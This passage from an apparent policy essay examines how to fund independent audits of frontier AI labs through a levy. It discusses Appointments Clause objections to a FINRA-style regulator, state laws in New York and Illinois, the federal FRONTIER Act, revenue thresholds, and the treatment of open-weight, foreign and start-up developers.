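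The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Congress had limited the charge to what was "sufficient" for purposes set out in the law, and the company only advised an agency that made the final decision. The majority didn't require Congress to set a maximum rate. The dissenters thought the charge was a tax and that Congress had let the agency decide too much about it.

An AI levy could follow the same steps. Congress would decide who pays and what the money is for, the evaluation body would estimate its costs, and a federal supervisor would approve the budget and the rate. If Congress also set a minimum and maximum rate, as Thomas suggests, it would partly meet the dissenters' objection too.

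### Whether a supervisor's approval is enough

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional despite being supervised, and that an AI regulator modelled on it would be too. Zac Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and made the same case in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. His argument rests on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president to nominate and the Senate to confirm officials who exercise real executive power, though Congress can authorise another way of appointing less senior ones. FINRA examines brokers, enforces federal law and writes rules, yet none of its officials were appointed in either way.

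Hoefer replies that Congress should "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A federal supervisor could approve, reject or rewrite binding rules, and would review serious penalties before they took effect. After the telephone ruling, this seems to answer the delegation objection well. It answers Morgan only if the work left to the private body doesn't count as executive power. Testing a model and reporting the result probably doesn't, since private firms already do that. Demanding documents and imposing fines are much closer to what governments do. A pooled fund that spends a government-approved levy on evaluators is therefore legally safer than a full copy of FINRA.

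Congress could also have the supervisor appoint the body's board, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's. The Supreme Court accepted those appointments in 2010 and struck down only the rules that made board members too hard to remove. But this would bring the board closer to the president's control. Thomas reads the Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that the president can now dismiss the supervisor's leaders at will.

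Thomas concludes from *Slaughter* that Congress should choose the supervisor for its expertise, because formal independence no longer protects the supervisor. Thomas also concludes that the evaluation body's independence should come from its own nonprofit board, whose members the president can't remove. Morgan would attack this second conclusion. A board probably can't be both fully insulated from the president and safe from Morgan's argument, so Congress would do well to give it little coercive power and write the minimum budget into the law.

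The Cato Institute makes the more practical objection that the supervision needed to make self-regulation constitutional also reduces the speed that makes it attractive. The SEC began in 1934 with a mostly residual role over the stock exchanges. Congress expanded its powers in 1975, and federal officials now closely control what the private regulators do. Cato would instead create several specialised evaluation bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, and only government could impose penalties or block a release.

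It is sensible to let only the government compel payment, but several bodies could each charge a levy on the same model unless one office collected for all of them. Approving a levy doesn't have to be slow. Under the FCC's rules, the quarterly telephone rate takes effect if the commission doesn't act within 14 days. An AI law could similarly give the supervisor a short deadline to object to a budget within the legal limits.

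### What states have enacted

New York has passed a compulsory charge on frontier labs. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large developer from building, deploying or running a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the state's costs. Registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

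The New York Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, will collect the levy. Its whole budget comes from charges on the firms it regulates, which by its own count number more than 3,000. It therefore has experience running a levy, and no lab could do much damage to its finances by refusing to pay.

However, the charge covers only the cost of administering the law, such as handling registrations and incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires labs to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. It also requires labs to pay "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year, the smallest of the six labs in the earlier example would owe about $1.7 million under equal shares but only $333,000 under a charge based on revenue.

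The penalties are modest. A lab that doesn't file its statement can be fined $1,000 a day, which the largest lab in the example earns in about half a second. A lab that doesn't pay can face a penalty equal to the amount it owes.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires labs to be audited every year but leaves them to buy the audits. A lab may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares. An auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year, sell the lab other services or employ someone who is about to join the lab. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether joint products like those of Accenture and Anthropic would count.

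Illinois legislators argued about who would be qualified to be an auditor. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that an early version would have let his next-door neighbour do it, CNHI reports. Later amendments clarified who could be an auditor, and the final Act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

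From 2027 the Act also charges labs a fee when they file a disclosure statement. It lets the state accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent incident-reporting and audit requirements, so if Congress created a pooled fund with assigned auditors, labs could use that fund to meet their Illinois duties.

California and Connecticut regulate AI evaluators but don't require labs to hire them. Kalkar and colleagues describe California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, under which a state agency will designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. These laws could give a future fund administrator a list of qualified evaluators, but labs that hire an evaluator can still choose which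 one.

### What Congress is considering

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Large developers would hire a yearly auditor under almost the same independence rules as in Illinois. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months. Its reports would go to the lab and the government at the same time, so the lab couldn't get a finding softened before officials saw it.

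Labs would choose their own evaluators, but evaluators would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to an under secretary of commerce, who could use them to cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one lab. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check an earlier one, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent in practice.

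The bill would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That should persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would also remove much of the fear of lawsuits that may have kept accountants honest. The government could still revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved inadequate safeguards.

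The bill's registration clause charges labs only a fee to cover the cost of registration, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for late payment. The fee wouldn't fund evaluations. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also relied on licensed organisations, which CAISI would have overseen.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The July bill would have overridden new state rules on auditing, according to BillTrack50. Transformer reported in December that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but would set no binding federal safety standards. It also described two rival proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a lab released an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act moves furthest from letting labs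 pick their own evaluators.

### Where to set the threshold

All three texts that charge labs use the same technical test, more than 10²⁶ operations in training, but their financial tests differ.

| Law or bill | Financial test for paying | Charge | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | More than $500 million in revenue last year | Share of the state's costs | Not required |
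| Illinois SB 315 | More than $500 million in revenue last year | Filing fee | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Registration fee | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Registration fee | Yearly audit, plus a report at least every six months |

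A lab that spent several billion dollars on a powerful model and used it only internally, with no sales, would escape all of these charges. This is a serious gap, because METR's work suggests that models inside labs can be dangerous before anyone sells them. A test based on spending alone would close the gap.

The technical test will also become outdated. Thomas points out that computing power measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. He would let the supervisor add individual companies that had arranged their affairs to stay just below the threshold. Under the July bill, the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let labs train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would cover fewer of those models each year.

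### Large firms that refuse to join

A compulsory levy doesn't require compulsory membership. Hoefer notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. For years before that, a broker could choose direct regulation by the SEC, which charged its own fees. An AI law could give a company like Meta the same choice. If the company didn't join the industry body, it would have no vote there, but it would pay the same levy and take the same tests under the government supervisor. It would save no money by refusing to join, and it couldn't complain that the law had forced it into a body run by its rivals.

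A company could still object to how the body spent the levy. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that a mushroom producer didn't have to pay a compulsory charge for generic mushroom advertising, because the charge forced it to support speech it disagreed with. Paying for model tests shouldn't raise that problem, but paying for lobbying might, so the law should forbid the body from lobbying.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

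Someone who publishes a model's weights for free may earn nothing from it and may live outside the United States. Thomas would put the duty on the American companies that deploy such models. Those companies could use an open-weight model only if it was on a government registry, and they would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. The public would pay for a model's first tests, and whoever resubmitted a failed model would pay for the retests.

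A shared registry would avoid a lot of duplicated work. If 50 companies wanted to use the same model and each had to commission its own $4 million evaluation, they would spend $200 million in total. One evaluation funded by a levy on all 50 would cost each company $80,000. But a person who downloaded the weights and ran them at home probably wouldn't pay the levy or check the registry.

Rules are easier to enforce against foreign developers that keep their weights private. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the industry body had certified it. Foreign firms would get no vote, partly because their staff couldn't obtain clearance for sensitive tests. He accepts that determined individuals would get around the ban, but expects it to cover most business use. In the long run he favours Google's idea that each country should test its own firms'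 models and recognise other countries' approvals.

Foreign companies normally have no vote, just as they list on American stock exchanges under rules they didn't write. But this could let American labs set tests that suit their own products. The supervisor should therefore hear foreign companies' objections, and those companies should pay the levy at the same rate as American ones.

### Whether the levy protects incumbents

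A fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. A $4 million evaluation would cost 8% of yearly revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but less than 0.01% for a lab earning $60 billion. Large labs might therefore welcome strict rules that keep competitors out.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer by limiting whom it covers. Rep. Obernolte's office says in a statement that tying the rules to large investments in AI lets smaller innovators concentrate on building technology. Hoefer would also exempt start-ups that use someone else's model and researchers who experiment with open models. Thomas would include start-ups that train their own frontier models, so that these firms have a say in the rules.

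A levy based on revenue would cost small labs less than paying for evaluations directly. At the 0.2% rate in the earlier example, the start-up would pay $100,000 a year and the pooled fund would cover its $4 million evaluation. Larger labs would be subsidising a competitor and would surely object, but it is hard to call this arrangement a barrier to entry. The start-up would still have to spend staff time on the evaluation, which a sliding scale can't reduce.

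The levy needs to rise gradually above the exemption threshold. If labs with $500 million or less in revenue paid nothing and all others paid 0.2% of their total revenue, a lab that grew from $499 million to $501 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $1 million. Charging only the revenue above $500 million would reduce that bill to $2,000. In the six-lab example, this would cost the fund $6 million of its $300 million budget, which raising the rate to about 0.204% would recover.

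Small labs that are exempt from the levy should still have their models evaluated if the models are powerful enough, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.
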